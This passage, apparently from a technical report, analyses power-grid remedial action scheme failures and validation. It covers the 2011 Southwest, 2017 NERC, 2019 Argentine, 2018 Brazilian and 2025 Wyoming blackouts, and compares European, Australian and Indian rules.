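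None of the schemes malfunctioned, but there were errors elsewhere, starting with the skipped switching step. IID had also set the Ramon transformer's relay to trip at 207 per cent of the transformer's rating instead of the intended 120, which delayed the cascade by about four minutes. A bad fuse connection disabled one underfrequency relay at La Rosita. The S Line scheme acted as designed, so whether its action counts as a misoperation depends on the definition. It would fit the Texas category for schemes that cause an unintended adverse response in the network.

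Both schemes would have passed a functional test, because each detected its condition and took its programmed action. A simulation could have exposed the danger if it had included both schemes and a network in which the S Line was IID's last connection. In its plan for that day, IID had already predicted that losing both Coachella Valley transformers would overload the S Line and make the S Line scheme trip generation. But IID had not linked the loss of those transformers to the Hassayampa–North Gila line in its studies.

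FERC and NERC found that the operating limits on that line and on Path 44 were invalid on the day of the blackout because the studies had left out such schemes. They concluded that owners should periodically study and coordinate all such schemes, including safety nets. PRC-012-2 later made the planning coordinator responsible for checking how schemes interact.

### The false switch position of August 2017

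NERC's *Incorrect Field Modification and RAS Operation Lead to Partial System Collapse*, published in October 2018, describes a case in which one wrong signal caused an outage and stopped the scheme from responding to it. NERC does not name the utility, which is in the area of NPCC, the northeastern regional body.

On 9 August 2017 the utility began a month-long replacement of a disconnect switch, which isolates a line from its substation, on a 500-kilovolt line, Line A. Crews installed a temporary bypass to keep the line in service. A technician also had to make the protective relays treat the switch as closed during the work, which he did at an auxiliary relay that passes the switch's position to other equipment.

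The crew had asked for the switch to be closed because they needed the clearance to remove it. The technician assumed it was open, as it usually is when a line is out of service, and reversed the signal, which made the relays treat the closed switch as open. He had not checked the switch or the "open" and "closed" labels on the auxiliary relay.

The utility put Line A back into service early on 10 August, and the false signal had two effects. First, it turned on stub bus protection, which covers the short length of conductor that stays live between a line's open disconnect switch and the closed breakers nearby. No load current should flow there, so the protection treats a large current as a fault. Second, the signal stopped the remedial action scheme from monitoring for the loss of Line A. The scheme's designers had intended this monitoring to stop one second after the switch opened, because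 the line would already be out of service.

Around midday, as generation in the region increased, the flow on Line A exceeded the setting of the stub bus protection, which tripped the line although it was healthy. The scheme had armed automatically to trip Lines B, C and D, some generation and several large industrial customers if Line A was lost, and the reliability coordinator later confirmed that the arming was correct. But the scheme did not respond to the loss of Line A, and Line B stayed in service for 58 seconds until its overvoltage protection tripped it.

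The region now had a large imbalance between generation and load. Two more lines tripped during the power swings. Relays tripped three others on high frequency, one because of old firmware and two because of unsuitable settings. A large part of the utility's network separated from the rest, customers lost supply, and generators tripped. A small pocket stayed energized on local generation.

A single auxiliary relay in the wrong position caused both the loss of Line A and the scheme's failure to respond. A failure analysis could have found this weakness if the engineers had included the relay and considered what would happen if it gave the wrong position. An earlier functional test would not have found it, because everything worked until the technician changed the signal.

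Checking the arming status would not have helped either, because the scheme was armed. It had stopped monitoring one line, and the utility received no alarm. NERC suggests adding an alarm for any contingency blocked by something other than the scheme's master control. The utility agreed only to explore the idea for its most critical equipment. Comparing the switch signal with the line's power flow might also have revealed the problem, since Line A carried power for several hours while its switch appeared to be open. The utility also rewrote its procedures to require staff to check the positions of the main equipment and the auxiliary relay before changing either.

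### An operation without a triggering outage

The clearest case of inadvertent operation has the fewest published details. According to an August 2019 entry in NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide*, an "external physical action" set off a remedial action scheme, which tripped a large amount of generation and shed load. The scheme responded according to its settings, but the trigger was false.

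The inadvertent-operation test in PRC-012-2 covers such a case if the owner passed it by showing that the network can withstand the scheme's action. It offers less protection if the owner passed by showing that no single faulty component can set off the scheme. For example, someone who knocks a relay panel hard enough might close several contacts at once, including two that are supposed to confirm each other. Mounting duplicate relays in separate panels would reduce that risk, but an analysis that considers one component at a time would not show the need for it.

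### The scheme that PacifiCorp disarmed in November 2025

On 13 November 2025, PacifiCorp opened a 500-kilovolt line in Wyoming for planned work, and within six seconds about 250,000 customers in four states had lost power. Two such lines carry wind and other generation from the Aeolus substation, one to Clover and the other to Anticline. A remedial action scheme is meant to trip wind generation if either line is lost. WECC and NERC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026) explains why the scheme did not trip any generation that day.

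PacifiCorp planned to take the Aeolus–Clover line out at 8 a.m., but the field crew was not available until noon. Wind generation rose in the meantime. Several other lines were already out for maintenance, and a neighbouring utility had taken equipment out at its Miracle Mile substation. RC West, the reliability coordinator for PacifiCorp's lines, calculated that allowing both outages at once would require cutting wind generation by 820 MW, from 3,300 MW to about 2,500 MW.

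The Miracle Mile equipment returned to service just before noon, and RC West told PacifiCorp that it could hold off on the wind reductions. PacifiCorp took this to mean that the Aeolus–Clover outage no longer required a reduction, but RC West still expected one before the switching. The two spoke again at 12:20, mostly about a communications failure in Utah, and did not discover the misunderstanding.

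Before the switching, PacifiCorp followed its operating manual and disarmed the scheme by raising its arming level above the actual flow. An armed scheme could have responded to the deliberate opening of the line as if it were an accidental loss and tripped wind farms. As a safeguard, PacifiCorp usually ran its contingency analysis without the scheme and, if the results showed a problem, reduced generation before opening the line.

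The safeguard failed because the analysis was wrong. PacifiCorp's software calculated that the voltage at Aeolus would fall to 450 kilovolts, which should have raised an alarm, but nobody had enabled the low-voltage alarms for that substation when it entered service in 2020. The calculated voltage was also too high, because 43 per cent of generators in the software's model had missing or ineffective limits on their reactive power and could therefore support the voltage more than real machines can.

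Two other control centres were also simulating the network, but they treated the scheme differently:

| Control centre | Assumption about the scheme | Result before the switching |
|---|---|---|
| PacifiCorp | Disarmed | Low voltage, but no alarm |
| RC West | Trips no generation | Low voltage, and no solution for some outages |
| SPP, the neighbouring reliability coordinator | Armed and working | No problem |

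RC West's software gave a correct warning, but the operators doubted it. They had seen about 64 unsolved results in the area over the previous two months, and offline studies had found no real problem behind any of them. They also noticed that the scheme was tripping nothing in the simulation but had no reason to think PacifiCorp had disarmed it. PacifiCorp had not told them, and the only sign was a small box on a display changing from solid to empty. An engineer was still investigating when PacifiCorp opened the line.

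The voltage at Aeolus fell to 138 kilovolts in less than 0.4 seconds, and the Aeolus–Anticline line tripped. Another 13 lines tripped within about 0.3 seconds. An electrical island formed in north-east Wyoming and western South Dakota but soon collapsed. The western grid lost about 4,850 MW of generation and 1,120 MW of load, and some customers were without power for more than nine hours.

If the scheme had been armed, opening the line would presumably have tripped wind generation, which PacifiCorp was trying to avoid but the network needed. SPP's results suggest tripping it might have prevented the collapse, but SPP had less detailed oversight of the area, which was outside its own, and WECC and NERC do not claim the scheme would have worked.

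No test of the scheme could have prevented this, and a design review could have prevented it only if the reviewers had examined the procedure for disarming the scheme. PRC-012-2 lets an owner change an arming level without a new review. If the manual had set a maximum flow for switching with the scheme disarmed, safety would have depended less on the software being right that day. An automatic alarm to both reliability coordinators would also have helped. SPP would have known that its assumption was wrong, and RC West would have had a reason to believe its own results.

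As at PacifiCorp, contingency software failed silently at a company described in a June 2018 entry in the same NERC guide. The company did not discover that half of its contingency lists were disabled until its reliability coordinator called about a particular outage. Someone had changed the lists during an office study without realising that this affected the control room.

### Four kinds of cause

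| Case | What the scheme did | Main cause | Check that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S Line, 2011 | Tripped generation that San Diego needed | Design not studied with neighbouring schemes | Joint simulation of both schemes |
| San Onofre, 2011 | Cut off San Diego | Effects of correct operation not studied | Simulation of the resulting island |
| Line A, 2017 | Ignored a real line loss | Wrong field status after a human error | Check of the switch position; alarm for a blocked contingency |
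| External trigger, reported in 2019 | Tripped generation and load without need | Outside physical action | Study of inadvertent operation from any cause |
| Aeolus, 2025 | Nothing, because it was disarmed | Human error and faulty study software | Fixed flow limit while disarmed; shared arming status |

The categories overlap: the wrong field status in 2017 came from a technician's assumption, and poor communication between control rooms made the software errors of 2025 more dangerous. Human error also started the 2011 disturbance, but a skipped step at one substation should not black out San Diego, so the missing studies were the more important cause. Nearly all the useful checks in the table cover things outside the scheme itself, such as neighbouring schemes, maintenance work and the control room. Testing the controller more often would have helped little in any of these cases.

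Hardware is missing from these categories, although it has caused similar problems in ordinary protection. NERC reported in 2016 that an electrical fault in a substation's battery circuit had given a relay false breaker positions and made it misoperate. A 2021 entry describes voltage surges that created false relay inputs at a hydroelectric plant and tripped hundreds of megawatts of generation. A remedial action scheme that relied on the same kind of input could misoperate in the same way.

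These cases don't establish that hardware faults in the schemes are rare. Duplicate equipment and routine tests are meant to deal with such faults before they cause a disturbance, and when they succeed there may be no accident to report. The process that makes cases public is also selective. WECC's *What is Event Analysis?* explains that companies take part in these reviews voluntarily. It has a separate category for the failure or misoperation of a remedial action scheme, but the 2011 blackout might not fall into it, because both schemes operated as designed. Accident reports can therefore show how schemes fail, but estimating how often they fail also requires a record of uneventful operations.

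## Blackouts in Argentina and Brazil where the scheme did not fit the network

On the morning of 16 June 2019, a short circuit on one transmission line blacked out almost all of Argentina and Uruguay within about 30 seconds. A remedial action scheme should have tripped 1,200 MW of generation, but it tripped none. The line's owner had temporarily reconfigured that part of the network two months earlier. In Brazil, on 21 March 2018, about 70 million people lost power after a breaker opened while carrying a power flow that operators had authorised that day. The evidence about the Argentine blackout is much better than the evidence about the Brazilian one.

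Argentina sends much of its power to Buenos Aires over 500-kilovolt lines, some more than 1,000 km long. It has used generation-tripping schemes, known by the Spanish initials DAG (for "automatic disconnection of generation"), on such lines for over 40 years. Transener, which owns the 500-kilovolt network, also runs the schemes on it, including the one for the north-east.

### Moving tower 412

Gustavo Lopetegui, then the energy secretary, explained the temporary arrangement to senators 17 days after the blackout (transcript in Senado de la Nación, *Reunión de la Comisión de Minería, Energía y Combustibles*, 2019). Two parallel lines normally ran south from the Colonia Elía substation, one to Campana and the other to Belgrano. A river had shifted close to tower 412 on the Campana line, so Transener switched that line off on 18 April to move the tower, which it expected to take about three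 months.

Campana's steelworks use a lot of electricity. To keep them supplied, Transener built a bypass that connected Campana to the Belgrano line, giving the line three ends instead of two. Just before the fault, this line was carrying about 1,650 MW south. The dams at Yacyretá and Salto Grande were supplying 2,680 MW to the north-eastern network, and Brazil another 1,000 MW.

Lopetegui rejected claims that Brazilian imports had overloaded the line, because the current had never exceeded about 2,000 amps, below the safety limit of roughly 2,100 and the maximum of 2,500. His figures make overheating an unlikely cause, but they do not show that the flow was safe. If the safety limit was set on the assumption that the scheme would trip 1,200 MW, it was valid only while the scheme could do so.

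### From one short circuit to a national blackout

The slides for the hearing, by Lopetegui (2019), in *Acerca del evento eléctrico del 16 de junio*, give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:06:24 | Short circuit on one conductor; the Colonia Elía–Belgrano line trips |
| 07:06:25 | The scheme does not trip 1,200 MW of generation |
| 07:06:26 | Yacyretá and Salto Grande lose synchronism; the north-east and Uruguay separate, and the rest of Argentina loses 3,200 MW of supply |
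| 07:06:24 to 07:06:30 | Distributors shed 1,500 MW less load than planned |
| 07:06:30 to 07:06:36 | Generators supplying 1,500 MW trip too early |
| 07:06:54 | The remaining generators trip to avoid damage |

After the line tripped, the north-eastern generators were producing more power than the remaining lines could carry. They fell out of step with the rest of the country, and two more lines opened. This left Uruguay and part of north-eastern Argentina as an island with too much generation and the rest of Argentina with too little, and both parts collapsed.

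The loss of 3,200 MW was harder to absorb because it happened early on a Sunday, when demand was about 13,200 MW. It amounted to 24 per cent of demand, compared with the 14 per cent it would have been on a weekday evening with demand near 23,000 MW.

The scheme's failure explains why the north-east separated, but not why the whole country lost power. Argentine distributors must have relays ready to disconnect at least half of demand when frequency falls, which should cover the loss of about 40 per cent of generation. Together, the separation and the early generator trips removed 4,700 MW, which Lopetegui put at 38 per cent. Engineers from the National University of La Plata, who advised the government, concluded that the system would not have collapsed if the generators had stayed connected and the distributors had shed the planned load. Lopetegui told the senators that the blackout would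 then have affected about 40 per cent of demand.

El Heraldo's *Apagón masivo* reports that the blackout affected 50 million people and that restoring the entire network took 868 minutes, more than 14 hours. The trade magazine POWER (2019) reproduced a message in which Uruguay's state utility, UTE, blamed a "very large" fault in Argentina that day.

### Why the scheme tripped nothing

Lopetegui told the senators that Transener had changed the layout of the network when it built the bypass but had not reprogrammed the scheme to match, so the generators received no command when the line tripped. He said that Transener had admitted the mistake. *Análisis de vulnerabilidades e interrupciones del Sistema Argentino de Interconexión*, by Calcagno, Cantos Cornejo and Baziuk, gives the same explanation but relies on his presentation, so it does not confirm it independently.

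A more detailed account contradicts part of this. ENRE, Argentina's electricity regulator, commissioned a report from the engineering faculty of the University of Buenos Aires. Two students at UTN, the country's technological university, summarised it in UTN's *blackout 2019* (2024). According to their slides, the scheme did have a rule for the bypass, and that rule called for tripping 1,200 MW. It failed because the three ends of the line opened in an order its designers had not expected.

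If the bypassed line tripped, Colonia Elía and Belgrano would send the scheme's master controller a signal to trip 1,200 MW of generation. Campana would send a different signal, which would trip none. The designers assumed that all three ends would open together, so their signals would arrive within one calculation cycle. The controller would then act on the 1,200 MW signal and ignore Campana's. After acting on any signal, the controller ignored new ones for 20 seconds to avoid tripping too much generation.

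The fault affected only one of the line's three conductors, and the protection began an automatic reclosing cycle. The ends then opened at different times:

| Time after the fault | Event | Effect on the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 s | Reclosing cycle begins | None |
| 0.15 s | Overvoltage protection opens all three conductors at Campana | Controller acts on the zero signal, then ignores new signals for 20 s |
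| 0.92 s | Colonia Elía and Belgrano open | Controller ignores the 1,200 MW signal |
| 2.1 s | A line from the Yacyretá area opens | None |
| 3.1 s | A line to Salto Grande opens; the north-east separates | None |

The slides start the sequence at 07:06:22, two seconds earlier than Lopetegui does, but the main events occur in the same order. The students conclude that the scheme acted as Transener had programmed it to, but not as anyone had expected.

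The students' slides are second-hand evidence and may simplify the faculty's findings. But they reproduce the design rule and give timings to within hundredths of a second, while Lopetegui called his own findings preliminary. The two accounts may also differ less than they seem to, since Transener's admission that it had not properly adapted the scheme would fit either a missing rule or a rule based on a bad assumption. The students' version is more convincing because it explains how the scheme could have an action ready for the bypass and still do nothing.

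If Transener had forgotten to reprogram the scheme, a checklist for planned outages could have caught the omission. But if it had added a rule that failed when Campana opened first, someone could have ticked the item and left the defect in place, because finding it would have required a test with signals that arrived at different times.

Even the delayed signal might have been useful. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Transmission Failure Causes Nationwide Blackout in Argentina*, the scheme can disconnect generators in 200 milliseconds. If it had acted on the signal at 0.92 seconds, it could have disconnected the generators at about 1.1 seconds, a full second before the next line opened. Only a stability simulation could show whether that would have been soon enough.

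The bypass may also have weakened the ordinary protection. The students report that the three-ended line had only distance protection, which uses measurements at one end to estimate how far away a fault is. It lacked differential protection, which compares measurements from the ends over optical fibre.

### Blame and fines

Lopetegui held Transener responsible for the scheme's failure, but he also blamed generators and distributors for what followed. By his preliminary count, 5 of the country's 105 larger generating units tripped prematurely, including the Embalse nuclear plant. According to the students' slides, Embalse disconnected after 0.15 seconds at a frequency where the rules required it to stay connected for 25 seconds. Lopetegui also found that 69 of the 74 distributors had shed too little load.

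Transener and ENRE disagreed about how much Transener was to blame. Transener said its part in the blackout was due to a specific technical problem, not poor investment or maintenance. El Cronista, a business newspaper, likewise described the failure to change the scheme as involuntary. According to Runrún Eléctrico's *ENRE devuelve a CALF $ 645 mil por su accionar* (2021), ENRE found Transener negligent and held it responsible for not having equipment available and for not reporting how its protection worked.

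ENRE fined Transener 31.87 million pesos. According to Lopetegui's slides, the rules cap a transmission company's total penalties at 10 per cent of its annual remuneration. Five distributors received fines totalling 55.4 million pesos, more than Transener's, even though the blackout began on Transener's line. The fines make more sense if ENRE treated the separation of the north-east and the collapse of the rest of the system as distinct failures.

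Some critics also blamed the regulator, ENRE. In El Heraldo's *A un año del apagón masivo que dejó a toda la Argentina*, an observatory director named Ennis argued that ENRE's leaders had a duty to supervise the network. But according to the students' slides, nobody had told ENRE that the network's layout had changed. Both criticisms could be fair, because a regulator can require companies to report such changes and check that they do.

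### Belo Monte, 21 March 2018

Belo Monte is a large hydroelectric plant in the Brazilian Amazon. The substation and transmission lines that carry its power had opened only in December 2017. *Destaques dos Principais Jornais* (2018), from Brazil's energy ministry (MME), collects newspaper coverage of the blackout, so it is a press source and not an official finding.

According to an article in the 24 March issue, a wrong protection setting on one circuit breaker caused the blackout. The setting suited a lower flow than the line was carrying. The line was designed for 4,000 MW and was carrying 3,700 MW when the breaker opened. ONS, the national grid operator, had authorised full capacity that day because it considered the initial tests successful. After the blackout, it limited the line to 1,700 MW.

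Successful tests at low flow could not have revealed this error, because with 2,000 MW on the line, a breaker set to open at 3,000 MW behaves the same as one set to open at 4,500 MW. The error can be found only when the flow passes the setting or when someone compares the setting with the flow that operators are about to allow. That comparison requires only a list of every protection setting along the path, not a simulation.

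The blackout cut off every municipality in Maranhão and Tocantins and parts of at least five other states, according to Brasil de Fato. Maranhão's distributor, Cemar, at first blamed the blackout on a supply failure by Eletrobras Eletronorte, a federal power company. Borges (2018), a journalist at *O Estado de S. Paulo*, reported that the disturbance had also disabled the turbines of the 1,087 MW Estreito hydroelectric plant, damage that outlasted the blackout.

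The breaker opened because of a wrong setting, but that does not explain why the disturbance spread so far. A remedial action scheme would typically trip generators after the loss of a path carrying 3,700 MW. To explain why that did not contain the disturbance, investigators would need to know how the busbars (the conductors that join the lines) were connected at the nearby Xingu substation and which signals the special protection at Belo Monte received. The press account has enough detail to support a conclusion about the breaker's setting, but not about the logic of the special protection.

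### Temporary networks need their own tests

According to Lopetegui, the Argentine scheme matched the permanent network, which was due to return in July. According to the students, its designers had considered the temporary network but assumed that the line's three ends would open together. In Brazil, the new lines were already in place, but the permitted flow changed that day. The press account does not establish whether the breaker's setting had ever been right. Neither blackout therefore fits the idea of a scheme that engineers had validated for a network that no longer existed.

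An arrangement that will last only three months still needs thorough testing, because its scheme could easily have to act before the work is finished. Lopetegui's slides give a fault rate of 0.36 a year per 100 km for Argentina's 500-kilovolt lines. At that rate, a 200 km line, a length chosen for illustration, has about a one in six chance of at least one fault in three months.

Testing the bypass logic more fully would have taken little extra work. Three line ends can open in 25 ways, counting different orders, simultaneous openings, and cases in which one or two ends stay closed. At about 30 seconds a case, the pace of the Jim Bridger relay tests, a simulator could run all of them in 13 minutes. The tests would have covered Campana opening first, even if the engineers had not foreseen that overvoltage protection would cause it.

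If the students' account is right, such a test would also have suggested a simple correction. The controller ignored new signals for 20 seconds to avoid tripping too much generation, but Campana's signal had not tripped any. If the lockout had started only after a trip, the controller could still have acted on the 1,200 MW signal. The engineers would then have needed to test the new rule with repeated and false signals.

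Change control has to be quick enough for temporary work. NERC might well class a bypass like Campana's as a functional modification, but it gives reviewers four full calendar months, and Transener planned to use the bypass for only three. The owner and the reviewer could agree on a shorter schedule, or planners could study common maintenance arrangements in advance and keep tested logic ready for each. Operators could also withhold the switching permit until they have evidence that someone has tested the scheme for the new layout.

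If the test is not ready, operators can keep the flow low enough not to need the scheme. After the blackout, Transener stopped relying on it for a fault on the Colonia Elía–Belgrano line, presumably with a lower flow, until the Campana line returned. Limiting the flow from April would have replaced some cheap hydroelectric power with more expensive generation. Lopetegui defended the higher flows partly because they kept costs down, but that saving depended on a scheme that could not act when the three ends opened at different times.

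Transener reconnected the Campana line on 2 July. The Belgrano line no longer had to serve Campana, so the bypass rule no longer matched the network. Removing a temporary arrangement also changes the network, so the restored logic needs a check before operators raise the flow again.

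## How Europe, Australia and India validate their schemes

European law sets a few general requirements for remedial action schemes and leaves the method to each grid operator. Australia has far more detailed guidelines, but they are not binding. India requires studies and a mock test every year, while PRC-012-2 allows six or twelve years between tests.

### The European rule

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) is usually called the system operation guideline. Despite that name, it is binding law and applies directly in every EU country. Article 37 covers special protection schemes. A transmission operator that uses one must:

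- ensure that the scheme acts selectively, reliably and effectively
- evaluate, when designing it, what would happen to the network if it functioned incorrectly, including the effect on other operators
- verify that it is about as reliable as the primary protection of the network's lines and transformers
- keep the network within its security limits while using the scheme
- coordinate its functions, activation principles and settings with neighbouring operators and with the distribution companies and large customers it affects

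The duty in Article 37 to evaluate incorrect functioning is wider than the two failure tests in PRC-012-2, because it is not limited to the failure of one component. It would also cover a wrong arming level copied into every controller. An operator must work out the consequences of a false trip, but Article 37 sets no limit on how severe they may be.

The reliability requirement is also open to interpretation. It sets no target failure rate, but it probably leads operators to duplicate their schemes, since they usually duplicate the primary protection on important lines. Selectivity may conflict with over-arming. If the four-unit plant arms three units when two are enough, the third makes the scheme more dependable but less selective.

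The regulation also affects daily operation. The European Commission's definition of the "normal state" requires the network to stay within its limits after any listed contingency, once remedial actions have taken effect. If the operator counts the scheme among those actions, the four-unit plant can export 1,200 MW in the normal state. When the scheme is out of service, exporting that much no longer meets the definition.

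Article 37 does not require anyone outside the operating company to approve a scheme, and it sets no interval for testing one. Article 36, on protection in general, requires operators to review their protection strategy at least every five years. European operators' published evaluations of named schemes under Article 37 are hard to find, so there is little evidence of whether operators interpret "comparable reliability" in the same way.

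### Australia's guidelines

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the power system in the eastern and southern states. AEMO's *Draft Remedial Action Scheme Guidelines* (2022), written with the network companies, covers design, modelling, testing and review. AEMO's *Publication of Remedial Action Scheme Guidelines* (2022) reports that consultation on the draft has ended, and the final version may differ in detail. The draft defines a scheme more broadly than NERC does, because it includes load shedding by relays that respond to low frequency.

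An Australian planner starts by rating the consequences of three kinds of failure: the scheme does not act, it acts without cause, or it interacts badly with another scheme. For each, the planner rates damage to equipment, loss of supply and breach of operating rules. The most severe of these nine ratings becomes the scheme's rating, which, unlike WECC's old classes, accounts for false trips.

| Rating | Demand lost in one jurisdiction | Demand lost across several | Duplicate equipment on separate routes | Test on the live network |
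|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Over 50% | Over 25% | Yes | As far as practical |
| 2. Major | Over 25% | Over 10% | Yes | Where practical |
| 3. Moderate | Over 10% | Over 5% | Not required | Not listed |
| 4. Minor | Over 5% | Over 2% | Not required | Not listed |
| 5. Immaterial | None | None | Not required | Not listed |

Because the thresholds are percentages, the severity of a given loss depends on how much power the state is using. Losing 300 MW is moderate in a state using 1,500 MW, where it is 20 per cent of the total. In a state using 8,000 MW it is 3.75 per cent, which falls between the rows for "no restriction of supply" and minor.

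AEMO gives three examples of its ratings. A scheme that reduces the output of a 200 MW generator to protect one line is moderate. One that trips up to 800 MW after the loss of a double-circuit line is major. A wide-area scheme that trips up to 600 MW of generation and 600 MW of load to keep two regions connected is catastrophic, because its failure could black out a region. The draft has a slip in the last example. It lists the effects of a false operation as immaterial, moderate and immaterial, but gives the highest of the three as major. This doesn't change the final rating, because a failure to act is worse. As in WECC's old method, the planner assigns the rating before considering duplication.

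For ratings 1 and 2, each of the two duplicate schemes should, as a starting point, be unavailable for no more than eight hours a year, or 0.09 per cent of the time. A fault that went unnoticed for a month would equal about 90 years of permitted downtime, so an owner could hardly meet the limit without continuous monitoring.

The draft also has 19 criteria for judging a proposed scheme, based partly on the Californian grid operator's planning standard. They include these:

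- It should not be credible for the triggering event to happen and the scheme to fail.
- After a credible contingency, meaning one that AEMO considers reasonably possible, the net loss of generation should not exceed 100 MW unless AEMO and the network company agree on a higher limit.
- A scheme for a particular plant should respond to no more than four local contingencies and monitor no more than four elements or variables.
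- Reducing a generator's output is generally better than tripping it, if there is time.
- Operators should not normally have to arm or disarm the scheme as conditions change.

The scheme at the four-unit plant trips 600 MW after the loss of one line, so it would need a limit six times the default. Shedding 500 MW of load elsewhere would cut the net loss to 100 MW, but for a new generator the guidelines allow this only if the customers have agreed to it by contract. If overheating were the only problem, the owners might do better to lower the output of all four units over several seconds, because the units would stay connected and keep supporting the voltage.

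These criteria are guidance, and AEMO expects engineers to apply them more flexibly to schemes for rare multiple outages. The guidelines also summarise companies' binding duties under the National Electricity Rules, including routine testing of protection equipment.

### Testing before arming

The Australian guidelines go further than PRC-012-2 in one respect. Under PRC-012-2, a coordinator can approve a scheme without seeing a successful test. If a generator needs its scheme above a certain output, AEMO expects a full test before the generator exceeds that output. At the four-unit plant, the owners would test the scheme while exporting less than 700 MW, using simulated inputs where the real flow was too low.

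For a scheme on the network itself, AEMO prefers a "hard test", in which operators cause a real network event under controlled conditions and observe the response. This checks the network as well as the equipment, but deliberately disconnecting two major lines may be too dangerous. In that case, engineers can use a closed-loop simulator, or test from one device to the next and monitor the scheme more closely afterwards.

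AEMO also wants the operating documents before anyone arms the scheme, generally six weeks ahead. These documents should explain how to operate when the scheme, or a line it monitors, is out of service. Such a document might have helped at PacifiCorp in 2025, where the reliability coordinator had no reason to think the scheme was disarmed.

The draft sets no interval for repeating the tests. Network companies review their schemes during annual planning, after incidents, and when a new line, generator or load could affect a scheme.

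### The annual risk review

AEMO also studies risks to the whole system. In June 2021 the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the market's rules, replaced a review of frequency risks with a broader one that AEMO must carry out every year (AEMC, *General power system risk review*, 2021). AEMO publishes the results by 31 July.

In its yearly review, AEMO selects a few priority risks to assess, such as the loss of several large generators, and also reviews the emergency schemes that respond to high or low frequency. Unlike NERC's five-year evaluation, the review does not re-evaluate every remedial action scheme. AEMO's *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026) lists the growing complexity of remedial action schemes as a risk, but not as one of its four priorities.

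That complexity is already considerable in New South Wales. The control scheme for the Waratah Super Battery monitors 36 circuits, 18 of which can normally trigger it. When a line would otherwise overload, the scheme makes the battery supply power and reduces the output of selected generators. Transgrid (2025), the state's transmission company, put the scheme's cost at $16 million. The 18 circuits form 153 pairs, and each pair could in principle fail at several levels of loading, so testing one circuit at a time would cover only a small part of the conditions the scheme might face.

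Planners can sometimes avoid such complexity. An early design for HumeLink, a 500-kilovolt project in the same state, would have rapidly disconnected a lot of generation and load if both lines were lost. Later studies indicated that a simpler scheme or another measure might be enough. AEMO is starting a programme on modelling and assessing schemes and their interactions. Until it produces results, Australia's published material describes the interaction problem better than any solution.

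### South Australia after the 2016 blackout

On 28 September 2016, severe storms damaged transmission lines in South Australia, and wind farms cut their output by 456 MW within a few seconds. Replacement power flowed in over the Heywood interconnector, the state's only alternating-current link to the rest of the market. The interconnector overloaded and tripped, and the whole state lost supply.

ElectraNet, the state's transmission company, then introduced the System Integrity Protection Scheme (SIPS). The AEMC Reliability Panel's *Revoking the SA protected event* (2023) describes how the scheme detects power swings on Heywood that indicate a loss of generation in the state. Its first stage makes batteries supply power, and its second disconnects customers. If the state still falls out of step with its neighbours, a third stage separates it from them. Because the scheme responds to the swing,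 it does not need to identify which lines or wind farms have failed.

In November 2018, AEMO (2018) asked for an upgrade to the scheme and wanted to keep a temporary limit of 250 MW on imports over Heywood whenever forecasters expected destructive winds. The limit and the scheme worked together. If the state were importing 600 MW and lost 500 MW of generation, Heywood would have to carry 1,100 MW until something else responded. With imports limited to 250 MW, it would have to carry 750 MW. In this example, the limit reduced the help needed from batteries and load shedding by 350 MW, but it also reduced imports during storms by the same amount.

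The Reliability Panel, which sets security standards for the market, accepted this approach on 20 June 2019 and declared the loss of several transmission elements in such winds a "protected event". This let AEMO limit flows in advance even though the event was too unlikely to count as credible. The upgrade became the Wide Area Protection Scheme. According to AEMO (2023), it was meant to make a Heywood trip less likely after the loss of up to 500 MW of generation in the state, slightly more than the wind farms had lost in 2016.

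In mid-2023, more than four years after the request, AEMO (2023) still described putting the upgrade into service as a future step. By then a second interconnector was under construction, and the scheme needed modifications to work with it.

The new link also led the AEMC Reliability Panel to revoke the protected event. The panel expected AEMO to manage the risk better under a newer procedure, in which the operator temporarily treats an unlikely event as credible when abnormal conditions make it more likely. The revocation took effect on 30 March 2024, just before the link's planned energisation in April, but the companies did not commission the link until November. The delay shows the risk of tying a protective measure to a construction date, although it did not necessarily leave the state exposed, because AEMO could still limit flows in the meantime.

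AEMO publishes reports on individual incidents, but there seems to be no public count of how often SIPS has acted correctly, acted falsely or failed to act. South Australia has not had another state-wide blackout since 2016, but the scheme is only one possible reason. AEMO also limited flows, the state gained batteries, and a comparable storm may not have occurred.

### Schemes for two interconnectors

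The new link, Project EnergyConnect, runs about 900 km between South Australia and New South Wales, with a connection into Victoria. Its first circuit has provided 150 MW of capacity since April 2025, and the second is due to raise the total to 800 MW (AEMO's *Project EnergyConnect* gives both figures).

A second link makes South Australia less likely to be cut off, but also creates a new way for a disturbance to spread. If the state is importing 400 MW over Heywood and 500 MW over EnergyConnect when both EnergyConnect circuits trip, the flow over Heywood could rise to as much as 900 MW. Unless something reduces that flow quickly, Heywood may lose stability.

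ElectraNet had been planning for this since at least 2019. Its *Report on the Special Protection Scheme* (2019), prepared for the energy regulator, drew on the company's work on SIPS and the wide-area upgrade, including their design, operating times and choice of customers to disconnect.

The successor scheme, SAIT RAS, has two parts. PAC World's *Enhancing South Australia's Grid Resilience Through Synchrophasor Measurements* explains that one reacts immediately to a defined event, while the other measures how the network is behaving and adapts its action. The first suits the loss of both EnergyConnect circuits, which engineers can specify in advance. The second is for complicated events, such as a loss of transmission followed by many rooftop solar systems switching off. Engineers have to test the two parts together because both could respond to the same disturbance and disconnect too much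 load.

*Closed loop analysis of WAMPAC solutions in South Australian power grid* (2026) reports a closed-loop test in simulation. Its summary reports robust performance in scenarios with several events and less unnecessary load shedding than with conventional schemes. This is evidence that the logic works on the modelled network, but not that every installed channel and breaker works.

*Managing South Australia's power system under non-credible contingencies with two AC interconnectors* (2026) describes the design, deployment and commissioning of schemes in three states, along with changes to the existing frequency relays. Yet in July 2026 AEMO still listed new schemes in Victoria and South Australia as proposed. These would deal with instability on Heywood or EnergyConnect after the loss of two interconnecting circuits. The two accounts may cover different schemes or different stages of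 the same programme, so the commissioning of some equipment does not mean the whole arrangement is ready.

AEMO plans to release the new capacity in steps. According to AEMO's *Project EnergyConnect Stage 2* (2026), the second circuit should be energised and tests started in November 2026. ElectraNet and Transgrid prepared the draft programme, which includes "hold points" at which the flow cannot rise further until engineers have assessed the results. The earlier programme, in AEMO's *Project EnergyConnect Stage 1 and Heywood Interconnector capacity release* (2023), explicitly aimed to find any phenomena missing from the models.

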